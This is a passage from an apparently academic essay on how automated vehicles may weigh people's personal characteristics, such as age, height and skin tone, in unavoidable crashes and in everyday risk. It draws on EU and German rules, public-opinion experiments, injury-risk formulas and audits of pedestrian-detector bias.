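Even very rare cases will occur if enough cars drive for long enough, so Himmelreich does not argue that they are too rare to matter. But their rarity makes them hard to recognise. Whether a collision is unavoidable is a matter of probability, since the pedestrian may jump back or the truck driver may return to the right lane. Suppose a forced choice arises once in 100 million kilometres, and a detector finds every one but also raises one false alarm per million kilometres. Over 100 million kilometres it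 would report 101 dilemmas, of which 100 would be false. These rates are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real cases for any very rare event unless the detector is extraordinarily good. A car that relied on such a detector to enter a special mode for choosing victims would nearly always enter it when the car could still have spared everyone.

This is a good reason not to build such a mode. It is also a problem for a ban that applies only once harm is unavoidable, and any formal test for "unavoidable" will have to account for it. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the EU's expert group, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), found it hard to pinpoint when managing risk becomes a genuine dilemma, so they treat dilemmas as a limit case of risk management.

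### Probabilities instead of outcomes

In the truck example, the truck's load is unknown, as is whether its driver will brake in the last half second, and the car can only estimate how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their seat belts, age and health, and the pedestrian may step out of the way. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Someone who would never agree to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 percent chance of his death to save five people, a judgement the standard trolley cases don't involve. Those cases also leave out who caused the danger and who is responsible for the result, which no court could ignore after a crash.

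The German commission conceded in 2017 that no technology had all the information needed to reliably forecast an accident's consequences, at least in the form that textbook cases assume. It made rules anyway, with future technology in mind.

The most thorough defence of the thought experiments is Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), which compares them to the ideal gas law. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law predicts how many real gases behave because the relation between pressure, volume and temperature carries over. Similarly, a trolley case can isolate a property of an action, such as killing someone rather than letting them die, to test whether it matters morally. If it does, it probably matters in more complicated cases too.

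Keeling answers the objection about risk with standard decision theory. A car that is unsure which of *n* possible situations it is in should choose the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\, u(a(\omega_i))$$

where *cr(ωᵢ)* is its degree of belief that situation *ωᵢ* is the real one, and *u* is the moral value of what the action leads to in that situation. Uncertainty enters through *cr*. Somebody still has to decide what *u* depends on, and Keeling thinks trolley cases are useful for that.

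The weighting ban can be stated as a condition on *u* that two outcomes have the same value if they differ only in the age of the person who dies. That condition makes sense whether the chance of death is 1 percent or 100 percent, so the ban is still meaningful for real cars, which work with probabilities. Keeling's answer helps less with how to distribute risk. A designer can't learn from trolley cases whether a 1 percent risk to each of a hundred people is as bad as the certain death of one. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whom Himmelreich quotes, believes that no principle from the trolley literature can handle everyday risk.

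### Moral rules and trained networks

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit software that reasons from principles, while engineers increasingly train networks that contain no principles. Keeling accepts this objection as decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a dilemma and return the permitted actions. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the best chance. A learned driving policy has no obvious place for such a rule. A company with a hand-written safety layer beside its network could put the rule there, but the car would still lack the survival probabilities needed to apply it.

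Keeling defends a different use of the cases. A utilitarian can judge the right action to be the one with the best consequences without wanting people to calculate consequences before everything they do. A moral principle about crashes can likewise guide engineers when they choose training data, rewards and tests, even if the network never explicitly uses it. The behaviour reading of the EU clause treats the weighting ban the same way.

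Keeling's main opponents, De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. They see avoiding harm as any driver's main safety goal. Keeling replies with an example in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let him slide into the crowd, killing people, or accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the skid. If only the amount of harm counted, the car would be obliged to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and most people would probably agree, so the amount of harm cannot be all that matters.

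De Freitas and a partly different group of co-authors later proposed an alternative in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*. People who pass a driving test get the benefit of the doubt about their common sense in situations the test did not cover. They argue that automated vehicles should probably not get it, and consider how to test the vehicles' ordinary driving. *Driverless Dilemmas*, in the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles, reports that the group wants these vehicles to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

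Keeling admits that trolley cases will never help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm. The practical tests are therefore more useful than trolley cases for most of an approval authority's work. But testing for equal treatment requires first deciding that a pedestrian's age should not count, and ordinary driving data cannot establish that.

### What the public would choose

Himmelreich thinks philosophers should not make this decision alone. People disagree deeply about trolley cases, and a society that has to adopt one answer needs a political compromise. The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018.

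Visitors to a website judged thirteen dilemmas in which a car that could not stop could either stay on course or swerve. The scenes varied in the number of potential victims and in their age, gender, fitness and social status, among other things. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the experiment assumed the car could, with complete certainty, identify everyone and predict who would die. The website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors selected themselves, and young, educated men were over-represented, so the size of the sample does not make it representative.

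The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were both much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and stronger in a largely Latin American group.

A carmaker that followed these results would break the German commission's rule 9, as Awad and colleagues recognised. It would also have to give an old man's life less weight in some countries than in others. Keeling objects more generally to deriving the rules from a survey. He agrees that a solution needs broad public acceptance, but argues that acceptance is not sufficient because a majority may favour something immoral. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the related practice in machine learning of using dilemmas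 to benchmark how ethical an algorithm is. A benchmark based on the website's responses would give a high score to an algorithm that preferred children to pensioners, as most visitors did.

People may also not hold these preferences at all. The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that age should make no difference. Visitors who thought so still had to choose who died, and the website recorded their choice as a preference. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), added the option of treating both sides equally, and most participants chose it. The weighting ban is therefore much closer to public opinion than the 2018 results suggest. But the two findings are compatible, because the same person can want cars to ignore age as a matter of policy and still save the child when forced to choose, and the ban applies to exactly these forced choices.

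### Small risks in ordinary traffic

Most decisions that affect who gets hurt come long before any emergency. Himmelreich's example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view. Human drivers judge by feel how much to slow down, and they differ from one another. An automated fleet applies one policy at every crossing, so a slight difference in braking could mean a considerable number of deaths and injuries over a year. Himmelreich builds on the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who wants to replace trolley cases with risk management. That means multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its severity, adding the results for each manoeuvre, and asking whether the distribution is fair.

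Engineers have worked on such choices for years. A 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson, from Google's self-driving project, describes an automated car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a truck on its left and a small car on its right. The automated car moves slightly towards the small car. A collision with the truck would be worse, so this may reduce the total risk, but it shifts some of the remaining risk to the people in the small car, who have no say in it.

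Personal characteristics can also matter in ordinary traffic, where nobody faces a forced choice between two lives. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' readiness to give way varied with pedestrians' age and race and with income, and a network trained on recordings of such drivers may copy the pattern. He also describes how American law gives manufacturers that want to limit their liability a reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones, because damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's family has lost.

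Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, connected the two debates with the idea of a statistical trolley. One pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car almost never ends in an accident. But if a fleet makes the same pass a hundred million times, some people will get hurt, and where the fleet's cars drive in the lane influences how many of the injured are cyclists.

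Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked Germans to position a self-driving car between two other road users by sliding it left or right in 99 steps. A collision with either neighbour was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the middle position made an accident least likely. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it and towards the one with fewer, accepting a higher chance of an accident to make a severe one less likely. They did so even when they had to imagine being in the self-driving car. This was surprising because earlier surveys, using scenarios in which deaths were certain, had found that people approve of cars that save the greatest number but want to ride in one that protects its passengers.

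Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was only marginally significant when there was one person on each side. Krügel and Uhl started with 4,104 people meant to represent Germany but kept only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly, and this smaller group may not be representative. The scenes showed only numbers of people and types of vehicle, so the results don't show whether participants would also have given more room to young people.

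### Twenty centimetres

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year on two-lane roads with oncoming traffic, leaving 1.5 metres to the cyclist. Assume that this injures 40 cyclists and 10 people in oncoming cars, each of which carries one person. Assume also that every extra 20 centimetres of room cuts the risk of a collision on that side by 40 percent, and that losing 20 centimetres undoes such a cut. None of these figures comes from a measurement. If the cars move δ centimetres away from the cyclist, the number of people injured each year is

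$$R(\delta) = 40 \cdot 0.6^{\,\delta/20} + 10 \cdot 0.6^{-\delta/20}$$

| Shift away from the cyclist | Cyclists injured | People in oncoming cars injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 cm | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| 40 cm | 14 | 28 | 42 |

A shift of 20 centimetres prevents 16 injuries to cyclists and causes about 7 in oncoming cars. A company that only wanted to minimise total injuries would stop near there, because the next 20 centimetres would cause slightly more injuries than they prevented.

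Whether the first shift is fair depends on the principle one applies. It fails the German commission's condition that a program must reduce the risk to every road user equally, since people who never cycle are worse off. Someone who both cycles and travels by car gains unless they meet these cars more than about 2.4 times as often in a car as on a bicycle. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues would allow cars to shift risk to other people by giving cyclists more room, as long as the total harm to those others does not rise above its current level. Injuring 17 people in oncoming cars would therefore be acceptable if human drivers injure 20 over the same number of passes, but not if they injure 12.

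Now suppose a learned policy makes the shift only for cyclists who look young. If a quarter of the cyclists are old, the fleet will injure 10 old cyclists a year instead of 6. The network causes the four extra injuries by responding to a personal characteristic, so the policy in effect gives less weight to old cyclists' safety.

The weighting ban almost certainly does not cover the car's choice of position, because nobody's life is unavoidably at risk when the car makes that choice. If an old cyclist later swerves around a pothole and the car hits him, there may be nobody else it could have hit instead. A lawyer could argue that the clause refers to an alternative *risk* to life, and that the car always moves towards somebody else when it moves away from the cyclist. But the car can avoid this risk by waiting behind the cyclist until the road is clear, though this causes some delay.

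If the clause applied whenever a manoeuvre carried any risk, even that of another driver running into the waiting car from behind, it would apply to all driving, and a car could no longer leave extra room for a child because it was a child. That would be hard to reconcile with the EU rule that the avoidance strategy should take vulnerability into account, and it would make the roads more dangerous for the people who most need protection. The narrow reading is therefore better, but it leaves older cyclists without the ban's protection in the situations where they are most likely to need it.

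The ban is still worth having. It settles a question the Moral Machine's visitors would have answered wrongly, and it prevents a manufacturer from selling a preference for the young as a safety feature. But it cannot simply be extended to ordinary traffic, where the law has to permit extra care for some people without permitting less care for others. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues suggest that before cars treat a group differently, there should be evidence that the vehicle can detect its members reliably, that they suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, and that protecting them will not leave another group worse off than it is today.

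## Which facts about a person the vehicle may use

A car that recognises a child may leave extra room, but it may not use the child's age to choose whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable. The rules therefore have to limit how the software uses a fact, and a list of facts that vehicles may or may not detect would be little help.

### Four uses of one fact

Suppose a woman of about eighty is still on the pavement when the vehicle recognises that she is old. Its software can use her age to take more care around her, to predict how she will move, to estimate how badly a collision would injure her, or to rank her safety against somebody else's.

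A vehicle mostly takes care before any emergency, by driving slower and leaving wider gaps, but care can start as early as perception. The weighting ban does not affect either kind of care. A network that labels images usually picks the most probable label. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that instead picks the label with the lowest expected loss, which takes into account how bad each error would be. In the paper's example, the network gives a 60 percent probability to empty street and 40 percent to a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as imagining one, "street" has an expected loss of 0.8 and "dog" 0.6, so the software reports a dog. A developer could set the loss for missing a wheelchair user higher still, but that requires a separate label for wheelchair users, and the paper's categories hardly distinguish between vulnerable groups.

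Age is somewhat useful for predicting movement. Among pedestrians in crashes away from junctions, *Examining Injury Severity of Pedestrians in Vehicle–Pedestrian Crashes at Mid-Blocks* links being over 65 to a 27.1 percent lower likelihood of darting or running into the road. The earlier research reviewed in *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* is mixed on whether older pedestrians are more cautious, and suggests that they may overestimate their own walking speed and misjudge how soon a car will arrive. In a planner's cost formula, a prediction changes the probability of a collision, *pᵢ*, but not the weight assigned to the person. The ban does not cover this use of age while the car can still avoid everyone.

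In a forced choice, a forecast based on age can amount to a weighting by age. Suppose the car must steer towards either a young man or an old one, and its software estimates that people in their twenties jump clear three times in ten and people in their seventies once in ten. The car will steer towards the young man because of his age. On the behaviour reading of the ban, that is a weighting, even though the software only made a forecast. If the young man is already jumping, the car can respond to his position and speed, which are not personal characteristics.

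The ban was written to prevent cars from ranking people. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, told Just Auto that nobody may program a car to "hit the man with the walking frame" when in doubt. In the same interview, he said that the severity of the harm has to count, so a car that could graze several people should not kill one person instead. These two statements are consistent only if the car can estimate severity without taking the walking frame into account.

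### The duty of care and the word "vulnerability"

German traffic law already requires drivers to take age into account. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations (StVO) requires them to rule out any danger to children, older people and people needing help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. This duty also applies to an ADS, because the European Commission requires it to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates.

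This duty rarely conflicts with the weighting ban. Slowing down for an old man delays the passengers by a few seconds and usually makes no one else less safe. A manufacturer could comply with section 3(2a) without having the vehicle recognise anyone's age, by making it pass every pedestrian as though he or she were eighty. Alternatively, the vehicle could set its speed by location. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the British charity Road Safety Foundation, recommends at most 10 mph around schools and hospitals and 20 mph on other streets where pedestrians and cars mix.

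The sentence on vulnerability, point 2.1.2 of the EU annex, is harder to reconcile with the ban because both appear under the heading "emergency operation". The sentence also covers mitigation, which means making a collision less harmful, so it can't be limited to ordinary driving. If an old person's frailty counts as vulnerability, the vehicle should consider it in the same situation where it must not weight people by personal characteristics.

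A narrower reading of "vulnerability" avoids the contradiction. Elsewhere in the annex, the European Commission gives "pedestrians, cyclist, etc." as examples of vulnerable road users, which makes vulnerability a matter of how someone is travelling. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) uses German crash data to calculate the closing speed at which a collision with the front of a car carries a 10 percent risk of serious injury. That speed is 29 km/h for pedestrians, 44 for cyclists, 48 for motorcyclists and 112 for car drivers. A planner can use these differences to favour hitting a car over hitting a pedestrian, without any information about anyone's body. Where the two provisions still conflict, the ban should prevail, because it uses "shall not" and the vulnerability sentence uses only "should".

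### A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old

The injury estimate is the difficult use, and published crash data show how much it can matter. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. For a vehicle of average height and the average mix of men and women, their formula for the probability of death is

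$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3.280 + 0.123\,(v - 42.79) + 0.030\,(a - 42.42)$$

where *v* is the impact speed in km/h and *a* the pedestrian's age. The subtracted numbers are the averages in the sample. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Impact speed | Aged 25 | Aged 42 (average) | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 60 km/h | 16% | 24% | 45% |

In a hypothetical crash, a car cannot stop in time to avoid hitting one of two people. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits a 75-year-old at 50 km/h. If it swerves, it brakes less hard and hits a 25-year-old at 60 km/h. A planner that minimises expected deaths using each person's age estimates a 20 percent risk of death if it brakes straight and 16 percent if it swerves, so it swerves into the younger person. An otherwise identical planner that uses the average age for everyone estimates 8 percent and 24 percent,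 so it stays in its lane.

In this formula, fifty years of age count for as much as 12 km/h of impact speed, so even with every *wᵢ* set to one, the planner would accept a considerably more violent collision to spare the older person. The planner uses only the product of weight and severity, so an engineer could get the same decision by giving both people the younger person's injury risk and the older one a weight of 3.8 at 50 km/h, and no one could distinguish the two programs by testing the car's behaviour.

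Which way the car steers depends on what the planner minimises as well as on the injury curve. Suppose both people would be hit at 50 km/h. The younger has a 5 percent risk of death and 55 years left to live, and the older has a 20 percent risk and 12 years left. A planner that minimises deaths would steer towards the younger person. A planner that minimises lost years of life would multiply each risk by the years left, get 2.8 years for the younger and 2.4 for the older, and steer towards the older person. Counting years plainly ranks people by age, but counting deaths looks neutral, so it could get into a planner without anyone at the manufacturer thinking of the ban.

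### For and against age in the injury estimate

The best argument for letting the planner use age is that it would save lives. In a hundred accidents like the one with the swerve, a planner that uses age would cause about 16 deaths, and one that doesn't would cause about 20. When the vehicle would hit either person at 50 km/h, the planner that uses age causes 5 deaths in a hundred cases, against 12 for one that picks at random. The planner without age also relies on an assumption about bodies, because it calculates everyone's risk as if they were 42. This underestimates the danger to old people by more than half.

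Age also differs from most other personal characteristics because people who live long enough pass through every age. Suppose someone faces the choice twice at equal speeds, once at 25 and once at 75, each time against a stranger of the other age. If cars choose at random, the person's two risks of death add up to about 12 percent. If cars always hit the younger person, the total is 5 percent, all of it at 25. Nearly everyone would prefer the second policy in advance, and it comes close to meeting the German commission's condition that a program must reduce the risk to every road user. People who die before they grow old are worse off under it. The argument doesn't apply to gender or lifelong disability, because people don't move between those categories as they age.

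This argument fails as a reading of the present law, though it would be a good one to put to a legislature. If a 25-year-old dies because he was not 75, his age decided the choice. If the argument were accepted, a manufacturer could evade the ban by moving a number from *wᵢ* to *sᵢ*. Frailty is also close to the centre of what the commission meant by "physical constitution".

Older pedestrians are more likely to die when struck, but the size of the effect is much less certain, which is another problem with using age. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, found that in American crashes from 1994 to 1998, a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph ran about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph. The Road Safety Foundation also reports a consistent and substantial increase with age in the German data. In the formula above, however, the effect of age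 on deaths just misses the usual threshold of statistical significance (*p* = 0.087). Compounded over fifty years, its confidence interval runs from no difference to roughly thirty times the odds of death. *Improving Pedestrian Safety*, a page by the German carmakers' association VDA, calls age an essential influence on the severity of injuries, but adds that nobody knows its exact extent and that it varies greatly between individuals. Bone density and musculature also matter, and a camera cannot measure either. The planner would be applying a group average to one person whose age it had guessed from an image.

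The data on children are worse. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, because the front of a vehicle strikes a short person differently. If an engineer put an eight-year-old into their formula, it would give a 3 percent risk of death at 50 km/h, and the car would steer towards the child in preference to any adult. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* does find that pedestrians up to the age of nine who are hit by a car have 0.36 times the fatality risk of people in their twenties, though some of that gap may come from children being struck at lower speeds. But Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, found that children had a higher risk of *injury* than young adults. A planner might therefore steer towards a child if it counts deaths and away from the child if it counts injuries.

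Allowing age would also make it hard to keep other traits out, because published injury formulas tend to contain several. Monfort and Mueller's full formula includes sex. For a man and a woman of average age struck at 50 km/h, the formula for deaths gives him a 9 percent risk and her 7 percent, so a planner using it would steer towards the woman. The formula for serious injuries gives him the slightly lower risk, so a planner using that one would steer towards the man. Neither difference is close to statistically significant. Tefft included height, weight and body mass index in his model to estimate the effect of speed correctly. That is a sound reason in a study of speed, but a planner that used the model would choose between people by how heavy they look.

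On balance, the injury estimate in a forced choice between lives should not depend on age. It can still use the impact speed, the type of road user and which part of the vehicle hits them, which is enough to decide Lütge's case of grazing several people or killing one. Excluding age will mean that some people die who could have lived, though probably few, because cars rarely face such a choice. Manufacturers can also save lives without choosing between people, for instance by lowering the bonnet. In the American crashes, raising its front edge by 33 cm, from a typical car's height to a typical pickup's, increased the estimated risk of death from 2.7 to 12 percent. An age difference of fifty years had about the same estimated effect, and the two estimates are equally uncertain.

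None of this rules out other uses of age-dependent curves. Schubert and colleagues developed theirs, which appear on Waymo's website, to help develop automated vehicles and evaluate their safety benefits. A developer can use such curves to decide how slowly to drive past a care home, where extra caution for old people doesn't mean choosing to hit someone else.

### Helmets, wheelchairs, uniforms and height

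Two cyclists are riding ahead, one with a helmet and one without, and the car must hit one of them. A planner that minimises injuries chooses the one with the helmet, which punishes caution. Suppose a helmet lowers the risk of death in such a collision from 20 to 15 percent. A cyclist riding near someone without a helmet then has a 15 percent risk of dying if she wears one, because the car is certain to hit her, and a 10 percent risk if she doesn't, because the car is equally likely to hit either of them. The helmet makes her less safe in this accident, although it is still worth wearing for all the others.

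The weighting ban probably doesn't cover helmets, because a helmet is removable equipment and hard to call a personal characteristic. A cyclist without a helmet is also more vulnerable in the everyday sense, so a broad reading of point 2.1.2 would push the car towards the cyclist wearing one. This is another reason to read vulnerability as referring to types of road user. Manufacturers should leave helmets out of the planner's injury estimate in any case, but a legislature that wanted to guarantee this would have to add protective equipment to the ban.

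A wheelchair is both a means of transport and evidence of a disability. It cannot move sideways or climb a kerb, whoever is sitting in it, so the vehicle may use these limits to predict the chair's path. The vehicle may not infer from the chair that the user is frail and use that to decide a forced choice, whether for or against the user. The distinction is slight in practice because nearly everyone in a wheelchair on a public road has a disability, so even a prediction based on the chair could leave disabled people as a group worse off.

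A ban on recognising people would be unworkable because a vehicle has to recognise police officers. The European Commission lists law enforcement agents among the things an ADS may have to detect, and requires the vehicle to interact with them safely. A vehicle that could not tell an officer from a bystander might ignore a hand signal to stop. Its software therefore needs something like a "police officer" label, which must not influence whom the vehicle hits. The German commission's list does not mention occupation, but "personal characteristics" is broad enough to include it. Otherwise the law would permit vehicles to favour people of higher status, as many visitors to the Moral Machine website did.

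Deleting age from the software would not be enough, because other information, most clearly body height, can serve as a proxy for it. Tefft chose 15 as the minimum age for his analysis partly because boys and girls have typically passed 95 percent of their adult height by then. A planner given only people's heights can therefore identify most younger children. But height also matters physically, because it determines whether the bonnet strikes a person's hip or chest. Schubert and colleagues therefore included height relative to the bumper in their model.

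The ban covers height even if the planner uses it only for its effect on the impact, because height is part of a person's physical constitution. The argument that a fact's link with age is a coincidence works better for facts that are not about the body. Walking speed is correlated with age, and so is being outside a school at eight in the morning, but a car that ignored everything correlated with age would have to ignore where people are and how fast they are moving. If the woman of about eighty is crossing slowly, the car may use her speed to predict where she will be in two seconds, just as it would for a student looking at his phone.

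## When the system sees some people less well than others

A vehicle whose software never ranks people and leaves age out of every injury estimate could still be more dangerous to children than to adults, because it detects children later. The EU legal concept of indirect discrimination, which covers rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage, fits this case better than the weighting ban does.

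### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Unlike most direct discrimination, indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

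Suppose a detector discards anything less than 50 pixels tall because small shapes cause too many false alarms. Its camera shows a person *H* metres tall at a distance of *Z* metres as 1,000 × *H*/*Z* pixels tall. An adult of 1.75 metres reaches 50 pixels at 35 metres, and a child of 1.10 metres at 22 metres. A car travelling at 70 km/h, with the shuttle's response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², needs 29.5 metres to stop, so it stops in time for the adult but hits the child at 39 km/h. The 50-pixel rule applies to everyone regardless of age. Whether the manufacturer could justify it would depend on whether a sharper camera or a lower limit was realistic.

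The directives would probably not help this child. They forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in the supply of goods and services, but the directive on age and disability covers only employment. A pedestrian is also not a customer of the company that supplies the car. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names all these characteristics, but it applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so it matters mainly for what the European Commission writes into its approval rules.

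Victims would also struggle to prove a case. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that existing anti-discrimination law helps people only once they have noticed that they were wronged. An injured pedestrian cannot know whether the car would have detected someone else half a second sooner. Orwat and colleagues add that legislators often wrote such laws for judges who assess a single case afterwards, so the laws are hard to turn into general standards that a product must meet in advance.

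### Whether a missed pedestrian has been weighted

There are three arguments against applying the weighting ban to detection. First, weighting means comparing people, and a car that has detected only one of two pedestrians cannot compare them. It drives toward the other pedestrian because that path looks empty. Second, the EU regulation covers detection in separate requirements. Third, no detector finds people of every size and appearance equally well, so a ban that covered detection might outlaw every ADS.

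The argument for applying the rule is that a detector's confidence can affect how much a person counts. A detector gives each person a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a planner can multiply the penalty for hitting someone by that score. Suppose the car must hit either an adult with a score of 0.8 or a child with a score of 0.4, and everything else is equal. The child counts half as much as the adult, exactly as if a programmer had set her weight *wᵢ* to one half. If her score is lower only because she is small, the car hits her because of her physical constitution.

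On the behaviour reading of the ban, a low score and a complete miss should both count as breaches when they decide who gets hit in a forced choice. The manufacturer sets the threshold at which a low score becomes a miss. With a threshold of 0.5, the software deletes the child from the object list, and her weight falls from one half to zero. If only the low score counted as a weighting, a company could comply with the ban by discarding uncertain detections, which would make the car more dangerous.

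Choosing the threshold is a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss a person than to detect one who isn't there. Chan and colleagues note that the German, European and international ethics recommendations don't explicitly mention this problem. A developer can lower the threshold so that the car misses fewer people, but it will then brake more often for things that aren't people.

However, few missed pedestrians are part of a forced choice. Most are alone in front of a car that could have stopped, a situation the ban does not cover. Their risk depends on how often detectors miss people like them.

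### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detectors detect people with lighter and darker skin equally well. They used street scenes from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and divided pedestrians into two groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. The test set contained 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin.

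An audit of this kind compares the detector's box around a person with one drawn by a human. The overlap score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Wilson and colleagues measured the average precision of eight detectors, which falls when detectors miss people or report people who aren't there. When they required an overlap score of at least 75 percent, average precision was 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. When they required only 50 percent, the figures were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box can distort the estimate of where someone is, but it is a smaller problem than not finding them.

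The team tried to rule out other explanations. They excluded small figures, partly because the same annotator would label the same one differently on different days. When they also excluded partly hidden people, the gap at the strict setting remained (74.6 against 62.1). The gap also remained in daylight. It reversed at night, but the night images showed only 15 people with darker skin. The whole sample was small. The team calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 16,000 people.

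Four years later, a larger audit seemed to show that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for people with dark skin. The result became widely known. King's College London announced it to the press in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) repeated it in a review of earlier research.

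The final version of the audit, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports that claim. On average, the detectors missed 29.7 percent of dark-skinned people and 30.2 percent of light-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors showed a statistically significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected at an overlap of 50 percent, and Wilson and colleagues had also seen almost no gap at that setting. The two audits therefore agree more than their titles suggest, and neither is good evidence that pedestrian detectors overlook people because of dark skin.

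Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found in *WIDER-FAIR* that a face detector performed notably worse on Black people's faces. But a pedestrian detector can also use the outline of the body, so this result may not apply to driving.

### Children

The finding on age survived the revision. Li and colleagues had two people independently label pedestrians as adults or children, with a third to settle disagreements. They used only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in full view. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often, as these examples show:

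| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

At night the average miss rates rose to 37.7 percent for adults and 63.2 percent for children. The detectors missed 17 percent of men and 17 percent of women by day, but 33 percent of men and 37 percent of women at night.

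The sample contained 591 children and more than 19,000 adults. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. This rules out the imbalance in the test as the cause, but a shortage of children in the detectors' training images could still explain it.

Body size is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues show that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes, as do the people detectors miss, but they do not compare children with adults whose boxes are the same size. A detector might be just as bad at finding a distant adult as a nearby child whose box is the same size. The child is in the same danger whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. More training images of children would help if the detector has not learned what children look like, but if it can't find small shapes, it needs a better camera or a different design.

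CSP has a smaller gap between its miss rates for children and adults than Faster R-CNN, but it misses almost twice as many children. A regulator that looked only at the gap would prefer CSP, although Faster R-CNN is safer for both groups. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that an earlier generation of detectors was also worse at finding children, so the problem has persisted across several designs.

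### Newer models and people nobody has tested

Li and colleagues tested detectors that are several years old. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent audit that includes two sizes of YOLOv12, released in 2025, and covers about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. It examines posture and visibility instead of demographic groups. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, while hiding part of the head raised it by 5. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the car, and most people crossing the road are seen from the side. All of these effects kept the same direction when the analysis was repeated with only the larger bounding boxes, so distance alone can't explain them.

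These results matter for children, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a small child up to the neck. They may also matter for wheelchair users, whose posture is unusual in the training data. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in common driving datasets and found that both children and wheelchair users were "extremely underrepresented".

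That shortage also makes it hard to measure how often detectors miss disabled people. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of over 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all indoors, in places such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) introduced an outdoor dataset because its creators knew of no public outdoor dataset that covered a range of mobility aids. Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. The American disability-rights organisation DREDF (2022) describes a test with images of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, as an example of someone who moves in a way an algorithm would not predict.

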